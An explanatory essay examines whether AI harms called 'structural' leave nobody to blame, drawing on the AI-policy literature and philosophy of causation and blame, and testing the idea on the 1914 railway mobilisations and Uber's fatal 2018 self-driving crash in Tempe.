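# Who Decided? Tracing Responsibility for AI Harms Described as Structural

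## What it means to say that nobody is to blame, and how to test it

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), structural risk is risk that arises from the incentives and environment in which people act, rather than mainly from one person's malice or one system's failure. Researchers use the term for harms for which nobody seems responsible, such as a market that becomes a monopoly or an arms race that neither side wanted. Historians and social scientists have long studied such outcomes. In AI policy, the term dates to a 2019 article, and structural risk is now one of the usual categories of AI risk, alongside misuse and accidents.

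People who hear a harm called "structural" may conclude that nobody did anything wrong, or that nobody could have prevented it by acting differently. These conclusions call for different evidence. The two researchers who brought the term into AI policy asserted neither as a general rule.

### The argument of 2019

In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe tried to widen a debate that then recognised two kinds of danger, misuse and accident. Misuse means that people use AI unethically, for instance to fake a video of a politician. Accident means that a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that both descriptions tend to stop at the last link in the causal chain, and so lead policymakers to focus on ethics guidelines for engineers, restrictions on dangerous tools and punishment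 for offenders. The causes often go back much further. A technology can change what people stand to gain or lose, and people who respond sensibly to the new situation can then bring about a disaster, even though the technology worked as intended and nobody abused it.

Their opening illustration came from 1914. On one prominent reading of the outbreak of the First World War, interlocking railway timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation. Zwetsloot and Dafoe noted that scholars still dispute how much the railways mattered. They then listed ways in which AI might change the situation in which people decide:

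- Nuclear deterrence: AI may help one state to track another's missiles and submarines, so that a frightened government has reason to escalate first in a crisis.
- Cyber operations: if AI helps attackers more than defenders, states have more reason to break into each other's networks early.
- Monopoly: AI may increase returns to scale and so favour big companies.
- Jobs: AI may make it more attractive to replace workers with capital.
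- Privacy: AI may make personal data easier to collect, pass on and sell.

In two further examples, existing pressures influence how people build and use AI, rather than the reverse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe partly attributed Uber's fatal 2018 self-driving crash to career and market pressure on the engineers. They also quoted Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained a speed advantage.

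They presented all this as a perspective to complement the other two. An analyst can apply it to any case, including one that looks like a plain accident. They hedged their claim about individuals, writing that someone who takes the structural view assumes at the outset that "in many situations" the danger would stay about as great if one agent behaved differently. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may help more to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

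That claim is about where intervention would help most. It leaves open whether somebody made the conditions more dangerous, and whether that person knew what would follow. Zwetsloot and Dafoe looked to legislatures, agencies and courts for domestic remedies, and thought the biggest obstacle there was usually regulators' lack of resources and competence. Regulators also have authority, and one can ask who left them without what they needed.

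### How the wording hardened

By January 2023 some writers had begun to treat structural risk as a category that contains certain dangers and not others. Jess Whittlestone and a co-author argued against this in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They argued that any risk can be examined in terms of incentives, so it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. They thought people should instead ask how much incentives matter to a given risk. They did identify some scenarios that need neither malice nor incompetence, such as capable organisations handing over control to AI step by step because they cannot otherwise stay competitive.

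That same month, in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, David Krueger (2023) complained that the word "accident" absolves the people who research, build and deploy AI. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, such as the risk of human extinction.) He wrote that they should have known better, and that some of them almost certainly did. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that the words had the opposite connotations for him. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" sounded to him as if "there was no specific person or organization that was in the wrong". Krueger granted that this was a good point about rhetoric, but still thought that structural risk is "often a better description of reality", because people who hear only "accident" will suppose that developers just need to take more care,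 and will overlook their incentives to take less. So Krueger considered developers to blame even though he believed they act under structural pressure.

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts AI harms into six types by accountability. Its decision tree branches on who created the technology, what they expected and what they intended.

| Type | What puts a harm there |
|---|---|
| 1. Diffusion of responsibility | No unified group, such as a company or an army, is primarily accountable for creating the technology |
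| 2. Bigger than expected | An identifiable creator did not expect a major effect on society |
| 3. Worse than expected | The creator expected a major effect but no substantial risk |
| 4. Willful indifference | The creator anticipated harm and allowed it as a side effect of a goal such as profit |
| 5. Criminal weaponization | Creators who do not act for a state intended harm |
| 6. State weaponization | Creators who act for a state intended harm |

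Their real-world example of Type 1 is the 2010 "flash crash", in which trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. They cite Zwetsloot and Dafoe's 2019 article for the general idea that automation can harm society when no one in particular is primarily responsible. That idea goes further than the article, which described harm without accidents or obvious misuse.

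Critch and Russell's decision tree makes a finer distinction than the citation does, because competitive pressure alone does not make a case Type 1. A company that lets its product hurt people because the product earns money is responding to an incentive. The tree still classifies the case as willful indifference, since the product has an identifiable creator who foresaw the harm.

The strongest wording appeared in April 2025 in a Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). The paper covers severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of mental tasks. It divides the danger into misuse, misalignment (the AI knowingly acts against its developer's intent), mistakes and structural risks. The overview figure describes structural risks as harms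 from the interplay of many agents "where no single agent is at fault". The text defines them in terms of prevention instead of fault, as harms from such interplay that would not have been prevented by changing only one person's behaviour, or only one system's alignment or safety controls. Shah, the first author, had taken "structural" as a denial of fault in 2023, and Dafoe is a co-author.

Even the definition in the text has changed since 2019. A working assumption about "many situations" has become the condition that makes a risk structural. Shah and colleagues do add that their four areas overlap and that many real scenarios will mix them. They leave structural risks out of the paper's scope because these often call for new norms or institutions and are much harder for an AI developer to address. They still expect some of their technical work to help.

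### Blame without difference, and difference without blame

The no-culprit claim is that nobody in particular is to blame for a given structural harm. It differs from the no-difference claim, which is that the level of harm would have been about the same if one actor had behaved differently.

Whether someone made a difference to a harm is a separate question from whether they are to blame for it. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), a paper on the logic of causation, gives an example in which an arsonist drops a match just as lightning strikes, and either one would have burned the forest. The forest would have burned without the match, so the arsonist made no difference, but the arsonist is plainly to blame. If the sky were clear and a careful walker's boot instead struck a spark from a stone, in a way nobody could have foreseen, there would have been no fire without the walker, but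 nobody would be to blame.

The arsonist's case also exposes a weakness in the "but-for" test, in which courts hearing injury claims commonly ask whether the injury would have happened without the act. Write F for the fire, L for the lightning and M for the match, each equal to 1 if it occurs and 0 if it does not. The forest burns if either cause is present, so F = max(L, M). When L and M are both 1, setting just one of them to 0 leaves F at 1. Applied naively, the test therefore implies that neither the match nor the lightning caused the fire. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl fixed this by asking whether the outcome would depend on the act in some other set of circumstances. Without the lightning, the fire would have depended on the match, so the match counts as a cause.

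A company that says a rival would have done the same is therefore answering the but-for question. Its replaceability, the extent to which someone else would have done the same had it refused, does not stop it from being a cause of the harm or show whether it behaved well.

### Many hands and degrees of fault

When many people contribute to a harm, each can say that their own part was small. Political theorists call the difficulty of assigning responsibility in such cases the problem of many hands. It lies behind the idea of structural injustice, which the philosopher Iris Marion Young made influential. *"Structural Injustice" as an analytical tool* (Sankaran, 2021) describes this as injustice that cannot be attributed to particular actions by bad actors. *What is Structural Injustice?* (Jugov, 2025), a review of a recent collection on the subject, explains why Young declined to blame participants.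 In her view, one person's contribution is neither necessary nor sufficient for the harm. People neither intend nor foresee the result, and they contribute by following customary rules in everyday life, such as when they buy clothes or rent a home. Young did hold them responsible for joining with others to change the process in future. But her reasons for withholding blame are factual claims about the participants, and they describe a shopper much better than a housing minister.

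The number of people involved does not settle whether anyone is to blame either. Jugov describes a thought experiment in which fifty million people each control a switch, and a victim is tortured only if all of them flip it. Any one of them can prevent the torture by refusing. The political theorist Jude Browne, who defends Young, replies that people at the switches know exactly how to stop taking part, while people who know that global capitalism causes injustice may have no idea how to stop it. Her reply depends on what participants know and can do, so it is a better defence for an ordinary consumer than for an organisation with a research department and a legal team.

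A commenter under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* suggested replacing the split between accident and misuse with the law's degrees of fault, which depend partly on what the actor knew. A company whose factory poisons a river acts with intent if it wants the river poisoned. It has oblique intent if it wants only to save the cost of a filter but knows that poisoning will follow. It is reckless if it knows there is a chance of poisoning and goes ahead, and negligent if it did not know of the chance but should have. If nobody could have expected it to know, the poisoning is an accident without fault.

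Legal systems draw these lines in somewhat different places. Liability (a legal finding that a person or company must pay or face punishment) does not exactly match moral blame, because some laws impose it without fault and plenty of blameworthy conduct is legal. Competition is not on the ladder. Pressure from rivals may explain why the company wanted to skip the filter, but it does not change what the company knew. That pressure could still matter if rivals' prices had really left no money for a filter.

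The political theorist Maeve McKeown presses the point about power against Young. She divides structural injustice into three kinds, which Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, summarise with her own examples:

- Pure structural injustice follows from people who act acceptably and mean no ill.
- Avoidable structural injustice exists where powerful agents could change an unjust structure and fail to do so. Rich states could end homelessness, for example, and do not.
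- Deliberate structural injustice exists where agents with the power to change the structure keep it unjust for their own gain. McKeown's case is the multinational companies that threaten governments with capital flight to hold down pay and conditions for garment workers.

All three kinds have structural causes, but only the pure kind supports the claim that nobody is to blame, because McKeown holds the powerful agents morally responsible in the other two.

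The kinds are not always easy to tell apart. Bufacchi (2024), in *Where is the injustice in structural injustice?*, objects that McKeown does not analyse intention enough, although the deliberate kind depends on it. Branford and Kraft find a mixed case when they apply the scheme to AI benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. The race for high scores resembles the pure kind in that no single actor created it and most participants mean well. Branford and Kraft class it as avoidable, however, because the harms are now foreseeable and the richest laboratories could change the practice. On that reasoning, an injustice can start out pure and become avoidable as people learn what it does.

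There is also a practical case for leaving blame out. Catherine Lu, a contributor to the collection Jugov reviews, reads Young as avoiding the language of fault because it hinders the reforms that an unjust structure needs. Jugov counters with the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's objection that if states and elites are excused for neglecting their duties in the past, they have less reason to carry them out in the future.

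### Degree of responsibility

The forest fire and the fifty million switches differ in how far each contributor was from being decisive, which can be measured. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2018) defines an actor's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make that actor's choice decisive. An actor whose choice did not cause the outcome has degree 0.

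Suppose a candidate wins a vote 11–0. If one voter changes sides, the candidate still wins 10–1. Five other voters must switch first, making the count 6–5, before that voter's switch can reverse the result. So k = 5, and each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the original vote is 6–5, any member of the majority can reverse it alone, so k = 0 and each of those six voters has degree 1, while the five on the losing side have degree 0. For the arsonist, k = 1 because only the lightning has to be removed, and the degree is 1/2. Everyone at the fifty million switches has degree 1.

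These numbers add up to 11/6 in the unanimous vote and to 6 in the close one, so they are not shares of a fixed amount of blame.

The result depends heavily on who counts as an actor. If the eleven voters are company directors who unanimously approve a dangerous product, no single director could have prevented the harm by acting differently, so on a literal reading the case comes close to the DeepMind definition of a structural risk. But the board as a whole could have stopped the product with one decision, so its degree of responsibility is 1. Similarly, if five companies each sell a product that would do all the damage on its own, each company has k = 4 and a degree of 1/5. A regulator that could have kept all five products off the market but did nothing has a degree of 1.

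Chockler and Halpern account for knowledge with a second measure, degree of blame. It is the degree of responsibility that an agent should have expected, given what the agent knew, or ought to have known, before acting. They describe a doctor whose treatment kills a patient because of a side effect the doctor didn't know about. The doctor may have a degree of responsibility of 1 and still deserve no blame, unless the doctor should have known. In a firing squad of ten where only one rifle holds live bullets and nobody knows which, the marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

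This arithmetic does not give a moral verdict. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and alternative actions out of their definitions, and they remark that one cannot judge Truman's decision to drop the atomic bombs without asking what else he could have done. The result also depends on what the analyst puts into the model. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* explains that a factor the analyst fixes as background cannot come out as a cause, much as lawyers treat the oxygen in the air as a condition of a fire and the lightning as its cause. An analyst who takes the law and the market as given will therefore never find that a legislature caused anything, and will find only careless engineers if the model leaves out competition.

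### Four questions for each case

For any harm that someone calls structural, four questions separate what the label runs together.

1. Who had authority? The people to look for are decision makers: persons or bodies, such as executives, boards, regulators, ministers and legislatures, with authority over a choice that contributed to the harm. They include those who set the incentives under which others acted.
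2. What did they know? The ladder from intent to accident applies here, and documents from the time are better evidence than later recollection.
3. What safer option was open? A choice was avoidable if a safer option was known, permitted and affordable at the time.
4. Would taking that option have changed the harm? The answer depends on what rivals, successors or other governments would have done next.

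The questions about authority, knowledge and options test the no-culprit claim. If the record shows that a decision maker knew of the danger and had an affordable way to avoid it, the claim fails for that case, however strong the incentives were. This is a judgement about blame, and only a court or another body with legal powers can turn it into liability. The no-difference claim depends on the last question, which is usually the hardest to answer because nobody can observe what would have happened if the decision maker had chosen differently. The best evidence is often indirect and comes from another company or country where someone with the same kind of authority made a different choice.

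## The historical model: railway timetables and the outbreak of war in 1914

Zwetsloot and Dafoe cited a reading of 1914 that treats the railways as only one factor in the outbreak and scope of the First World War. The historian A. J. P. Taylor went much further, claiming that the war was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables", a line that opens Derrick's talk *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*. If Taylor was right, the statesmen had no real choice by the end of July, and it would be odd to blame them. Enough evidence survives of what they said and ordered that week to test his claim.

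### How mobilisation worked

Most of the soldiers in Europe's conscript armies lived at home until their governments called them up. Only trains could carry so many men to a frontier quickly. Prussia had shown the advantage in 1870, when it assembled 462,000 soldiers on the French border against France's 270,000. A double-track line could carry 12 trains a day in 1870 and 60 by 1914, according to figures Derrick takes from the historian Martin van Creveld.

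To use that capacity, staff officers assigned every unit a fixed hour, train and destination, as The National Archives' *Timetable mobilisation* explains. In Barbara Tuchman's popular account, quoted in Chicago Boyz (2018), the German schedule ran to 11,000 trains at ten-minute intervals. Because units shared the same tracks, a late train held up the ones behind it, and sending an army somewhere else required a new schedule.

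General staffs also believed that whoever mobilised first could strike first, and might win before the other side was ready. A government that saw its neighbour mobilise therefore felt it had to do the same at once. Germany expected to fight France and Russia together. Its plan, which Alfred von Schlieffen devised and his successor Helmuth von Moltke revised, was to defeat France within weeks, while Russia was still assembling its army. Once Russia began to mobilise, even over a quarrel in the Balkans, Germany would have little time to carry out its attack on France through neutral Belgium.

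Some of these constraints were physical, since no minister could change the capacity of a railway line or the size of Russia within a week. Russian planners calculated in 1913 that their army needed 13 to 15 days to mobilise and the German army 12, according to 1914-1918-online's *Pre-war Military Planning (Russian Empire)* (2014).

Germany chose to attack France first and was not physically forced to. Moltke's uncle, also called Helmuth von Moltke, had led the Prussian army in 1870 and later planned, according to StrategyPage, to defend in the west and place most of the army in the east alongside Austria. He accepted that this plan could not knock Russia out of the war and would mean a long conflict, which Germany would do better to avoid by diplomacy. Van Evera (1984), a political scientist, lists railways among the inventions that had strengthened defenders, at a time when Europeans increasingly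 believed that attackers had the advantage.

The younger Moltke explained these choices in *Betrachtungen und Erinnerungen* (1914). His staff considered a defensive war several times, he wrote, but always rejected it because Germany would lose the chance to carry the war quickly into enemy territory. Schlieffen had meant to march through the southern Netherlands as well as Belgium. Moltke spared the Netherlands to avoid making another enemy, so his right wing had to pass through a narrow gap near Aachen. For that he needed the Belgian fortress of Liège almost immediately, and he scheduled a surprise attack on it for 5 August, the fourth day of mobilisation, which left diplomats very little time. Yet Moltke himself doubted whether a short war was possible, according to 1914-1918-online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions*.

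France also depended on railways, but it did not tie mobilisation to an immediate invasion. President Raymond Poincaré insisted on keeping French troops ten kilometres behind the border, so that no stray incident could make France look like the aggressor.

### The Kaiser's order of 1 August

Kaiser Wilhelm II ordered mobilisation at 5 p.m. on 1 August, to begin the next day. Moltke was on his way back from the palace when he received an order to return. Prince Lichnowsky, the German ambassador in London, had sent a telegram at 11:14 that morning. According to The Gazette's *World War 1*, it indicated that Britain would stay neutral if Germany did not attack France. Moltke remembered the offer as also including a British guarantee that France would stay out of the war.

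The Kaiser was delighted and told Moltke that they would simply march east with the whole army. Moltke replied that this was impossible, because the deployment of a million men had taken a full year's work and nobody could improvise it. If the Kaiser insisted, he would have a disorderly crowd of armed men without food. The Kaiser answered that Moltke's uncle would have given him a different answer.

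Only part of Moltke's argument was about trains. He also said that France was already mobilising and would attack Germany from behind, and he did not believe that Britain could prevent it. As security, he wanted France to hand over the fortresses of Verdun and Toul temporarily, which the others rejected as an expression of distrust in Britain. On the railways, he conceded that as much of the army as the Kaiser liked could move east once the planned deployment was complete. Moltke was therefore defending the order of operations, and by "impossible" he meant impossible until that deployment was finished.

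The Kaiser accepted this, but he interfered with the plan that evening. A division was due to enter Luxembourg on the first day of mobilisation to secure its railways. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, objected that this would threaten France, and the Kaiser had an adjutant telegraph the division to stay where it was. When Moltke protested that he needed those lines, he was told to use others. He went home in tears and refused to sign the written confirmation. At about eleven that night the Kaiser showed him a telegram from King George V, who knew of no British guarantee and thought Lichnowsky must have misunderstood. The Kaiser told Moltke that he could now do as he liked, and Moltke sent the division into Luxembourg.

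Moltke wrote this account in November 1914, ill and without notes, after losing his post. He meant it only for his wife and warned that dates might be wrong. Even so, it leaves little doubt that the Kaiser had authority over the plan. He halted its first move with one order, and it remained halted until he lifted that order. Six weeks later he removed Moltke from effective command. On 1 August the Kaiser could have overruled Moltke or asked another officer whether the trains could go east.

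When Moltke called a deployment against Russia impossible on 1 August 1914, he had no second plan to turn to, and that was also somebody's decision. The General Staff had long maintained a separate plan for such a deployment and revised it every year until 1913, as Tuchman writes in a passage that Weapons and Warfare reproduces. Moltke then discarded it, according to the military-history wiki on Fandom. He did not mention any such plan to the Kaiser during their argument, according to HistoryNet.

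### Staabs's claim that it could have worked

After the war Moltke's words became public, and some railway officers took them as a slur on their work. Hermann von Staabs, a retired general, replied with an 85-page book defending the railway section, *Aufmarsch nach zwei Fronten* ("Deployment on Two Fronts", 1925). According to Tuchman, he argued that, given notice on 1 August, he could have had four of Germany's seven armies in the east by 15 August, leaving three to defend the west.

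Staabs answered a somewhat easier question than the Kaiser's, since the Kaiser wanted to send the whole army. But Staabs's proposal does address Moltke's worry about leaving the French border undefended. The date also fits the Russian timetable fairly well, as the German armies would have arrived about when the Russians finished mobilising.

It is less clear how well Staabs proved his point. Tuchman mentions pages of charts and graphs, but a reader whose notes appear on the same page of Weapons and Warfare found that Staabs argues in general terms in the crucial chapter and does not use the details of the old eastern plan. Staabs also had colleagues to defend and eleven years of hindsight, and nobody could test his schedule. However, Tuchman reports that the army's annual exercises trained railway officials to redirect traffic by telegram around cut lines and broken bridges, so German railwaymen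 were used to improvising on a smaller scale. The evidence suggests that a switch on 1 August would have been risky and disorderly, but doesn't establish that it was physically impossible.

### Partial or general mobilisation in Russia

Russia's generals had made a similar argument a few days earlier. Austria-Hungary had declared war on Serbia on 28 July, and Tsar Nicholas II hoped to pressure Austria without provoking Germany. On the morning of 29 July he signed two decrees, according to Mental Floss' *The Opening Shots of The Great War*. One ordered partial mobilisation against Austria-Hungary alone, and the other ordered general mobilisation against Germany too. His foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, could publish them if Austria did not halt its operations.

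The Russian general staff wanted general mobilisation and said that no plan for a partial one existed. According to a contemporary's account in *Russian mobilization*, the generals argued that calling up only the thirteen corps meant to fight Austria would disrupt general mobilisation. If Germany then joined the war a day later, Russia would be unable to defend Poland or its border with East Prussia.

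That danger was real, but it came largely from how the staff had drawn up its schedules. In 1912 General Yuri Danilov wanted to attack East Prussia and General Mikhail Alekseev wanted to attack Austria-Hungary, and the army settled on a compromise that did both. According to 1914-1918-online, the plan had two variants. One placed four armies against Austria and two against Germany, and the other moved a single army from the Austrian front to the German one. Neither variant covered a crisis with Austria alone. An 1892 convention with France also favoured Russian mobilisation against both powers, because France and Russia had promised to concentrate their armies quickly if the members of Germany's alliance mobilised. Diplomats and soldiers had written that promise, which railway capacity did not require.

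On 29 July Nicholas telegraphed the Kaiser that he expected soon to give way to the pressure on him and take measures that would lead to war. He approved general mobilisation that day but cancelled it in the evening after a telegram from the Kaiser. On 30 July Sazonov, who by then agreed with the generals, persuaded him to order it again. Nicholas still had a choice, since he was able to cancel the mobilisation and reinstate it the next day, though each option carried a serious risk. Partial mobilisation might have left Russia exposed to a German attack, which makes the Tsar's decision easier to excuse than his staff's failure to prepare for a war with Austria alone.

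### What historians blame

William Mulligan's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* (1914-1918-online, 2016) surveys more than a century of argument among historians about 1914. Luigi Albertini, an Italian newspaper editor whose study of the war's origins was the most thorough of the interwar period, placed the "final, definite responsibility" on the German military planners, because their mobilisation plans ensured war. He also criticised politicians in Vienna and Berlin for gambling on a local war, and Sazonov for misunderstanding what mobilisation meant. Taylor was inconsistent, and in his major work on European diplomacy he blamed the incompetence of the Kaiser and Bethmann Hollweg and the ambitions of German generals.

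In the 1960s the German historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany's leaders had planned a war of aggression since December 1912, when the Kaiser met his generals and admirals in what historians call the "war council". According to Cambridge Blog's *Beginning the Great War* (2014), they decided to withdraw support already promised to Austria and to postpone any general conflict until they had a larger army and a canal wide enough for their biggest warships, due in summer 1914. Fischer's critics, led by Gerhard Ritter, said that he read too much into ambiguous documents. Fischer's view had become the orthodoxy by the 1970s, although historians still dispute what the meeting meant. Samuel Williamson later shifted attention to Vienna and found that the foreign minister, Leopold von Berchtold, and the army chief, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, had their own reasons for pushing for war.

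Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spread responsibility more widely. Clark criticised Poincaré for dismissing Austria's charges against Serbia, the British foreign secretary Edward Grey for putting his alliances ahead of a peaceful settlement, and Russia for escalating through mobilisation. He called his account "saturated with agency", although readers sometimes take the title to mean that nobody knew what they were doing. He studied how the many individual decisions combined within a tightly connected system to produce an outcome that those who made them often had not intended.

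Scholars who disagree about German guilt can still agree that railway timetables did not decide whether war broke out. In the forum *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), Marc Trachtenberg disputes Fischer's case against Germany and doubts that military plans overwhelmed politics. He thinks governments moved closer to war partly because the danger of war gave opponents a reason to compromise. Dale Copeland answers that Germany preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia, because it wanted to fight before Russia grew stronger. He considers the order in which Germany and Russia mobilised a distraction from what each side wanted.

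Some of the evidence from Berlin fits Copeland's view better than the idea that officials were helpless. On 29 July Moltke sent the chancellor a memorandum that pressed for mobilisation against Russia and treated a war on two fronts as inevitable, according to the German History in Documents site's summary of *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*. Mombauer reports that after mobilisation a visitor to the war ministry found beaming officers congratulating one another in the corridors. Their mood is hard to reconcile with the idea that timetables had forced them into war, though it does not prove that they had planned it.

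### Whether another choice would have prevented the war

There is enough evidence of what individuals knew and what authority they held in 1914 to reject the claim that no one was culpable. It is harder to judge the claim that different decisions would have made no difference, and the answer depends on the date of the decision.

By 1 August it was probably too late to prevent a European war. The British guarantee did not exist, France had mobilised, and its convention with Russia obliged it to help if Germany attacked. If Moltke had sent four armies east, Germany would most likely still have fought France, but from behind its own border. Belgium might then have escaped invasion, which would have removed Britain's immediate reason to enter the war. The Kaiser seems to have thought so. When the first attack on Liège appeared to have failed, he complained to Moltke that the move against Belgium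 had brought him war with Britain. Moltke believed Britain would have intervened anyway once France faced defeat, but France would have been in less danger of defeat if Germany had stayed on the defensive in the west.

Austria-Hungary needed German support to attack Serbia, so earlier in July the German government could have withheld it, a safer option that did not depend on trains. Moltke admitted that abandoning Austria might have kept Germany out of war for a time, but he thought the same enemies would have attacked within a few years, when Germany would have had no ally. Stephen Schuker, another contributor to the 2017 forum, objects that German leaders had no intelligence showing that Russia would turn hostile once it had rearmed, while Jervis finds their fears reasonable. The closest comparison is December 1912, when the same Kaiser and Moltke withheld support from Austria and no general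 war followed. They may only have wanted to wait until Germany was ready, so the comparison cannot show that restraint in 1914 would have brought lasting peace, but it suggests that a different decision in Berlin could have stopped that summer's crisis from becoming a European war.

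## A fatal self-driving test: Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the employee whose job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed, was in the driver's seat. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cited this crash in 2019.

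The car in Tempe recorded its own speed and sensor readings, and engineers later simulated what other equipment would have done. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that looks for the causes of accidents and does not assign legal fault.

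### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's self-driving division had fitted with its own software, cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It was doing about 44 mph in a 45 mph zone when the radar first detected Herzberg, some 350 feet ahead. The table follows the NTSB's reconstruction from that moment.

| Seconds to impact | Speed (mph) | What the software did |
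|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Reclassified her as an unknown object and treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | about 45 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, soon predicting that it would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Returned to "unknown object", now partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around it |
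| 1.2 | 43.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognised an emergency and held back the brakes |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Handed over control as Vasquez turned the wheel |

The software took more than four seconds to recognise the danger, partly because it discarded an object's past positions whenever it reclassified it. It therefore never detected that Herzberg was walking steadily across the road. It also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and could predict such a path only for someone it had consistently tracked as a pedestrian.

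With 1.2 seconds left, the car could avoid her only by braking harder than Uber allowed. The company had capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of what the car could achieve on that road, and the rate at which braking could increase at 5 metres per second cubed. If avoiding a hazard required exceeding these limits, the software waited one second before braking, in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. It did not warn the operator during that second. It then braked to the permitted maximum only if this would still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

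Even without the one-second delay, the car could not have stopped in time within Uber's braking limits. At the permitted rate, the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to build up to their cap, longer than the time left. Braking immediately would have slowed the car by only about 8 mph before impact. By that point the design relied on Vasquez to prevent the crash.

Vasquez was looking down until about a second before impact. Her phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip, and she had glanced towards the bottom of the centre console 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no such activity. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time.

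The agency therefore named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It said Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to prepare for their inattention were contributing factors. It also listed insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

### The Volvo brakes

The XC90 came from the factory with a system that warns of a collision and brakes automatically, including for pedestrians and cyclists. This system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber told the NTSB that the two systems were incompatible. Their radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

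Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on. It tried 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle, assuming the driver did nothing. The brakes came on 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact. In 17 runs the car missed her because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

Volvo was testing its own product, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But the British testing organisation Thatcham Research got similar results when it drove the same model of car at a moving dummy with a bicycle on a closed course. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. If the factory system had been on, Herzberg would probably have survived, or at least suffered a much weaker impact.

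Uber could not have just left Volvo's automatic emergency braking on, because interference between the two companies' radars was a real engineering problem. By December 2018, nine months after the crash, Uber had solved it by moving its radars to another frequency and agreeing with Volvo which system should take priority. Until then, Uber could have kept its tests slow enough for the remaining safeguards to cope. When it resumed public testing that month, it kept to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph.

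### One operator instead of two

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat ready to take over, and the other used a laptop to record anything unusual. In September and October the company merged the two jobs. It told the NTSB that a new tablet had made recording easier, and that the change allowed it to run more test cars. Vasquez had begun her training as the second person and switched to working alone on 25 October.

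The remaining operator now sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and nobody sat beside her to notice if she stopped watching. A colleague in the passenger seat might not have seen Herzberg in time either, especially while typing. But it is hard to imagine Vasquez streaming a show for a whole trip next to someone Uber encouraged to report violations.

Managers had good reason to expect lapses. Psychologists have known for decades that people stop paying close attention to a machine that rarely fails, a tendency they call automation complacency. The NTSB had cited overreliance on automation in its 2017 report on a fatal crash in Florida, and had asked six carmakers for better ways to detect inattentive drivers. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber also used video from its cars' inward-facing cameras to identify 18 operators who had broken its phone rule. It dismissed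 nine and retrained the other nine.

Even so, supervisors rarely looked at the video unless someone had reported a problem. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings, although she had completed the route 73 times. She had no disciplinary record and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. The division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department. Its head of operations also served as safety manager, with no experience in safety management.

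Uber had also anticipated that pedestrians might step into the road away from crosswalks, and trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that did so. Yet the software they supervised did not include jaywalking among a pedestrian's possible goals. This is at least negligence on Uber's part, and arguably recklessness by whoever knew about the phone violations and still left operators to work alone and mostly unchecked.

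### Robbie Miller's email

On 13 March 2018, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operations, raised his concerns in an email. According to Gizmodo Australia, the email went to Eric Meyhofer, who ran the self-driving unit; Jon Thomason, its vice president of software; and five other executives and lawyers. The news site The Information published it that December.

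According to Corbett's *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (2018), Miller wrote that test cars "are routinely in accidents resulting in damage". He blamed the technology and the behaviour of the operators, several of whom he thought were poorly vetted or trained. He added that repeated infractions rarely led to dismissal. Smart Cities Dive reports that he also complained that the company had not promptly investigated some incidents, including one in which a car drove on the pavement. He urged Uber to put two people back in each car, according to The Verge Today (2018). He left the company that month.

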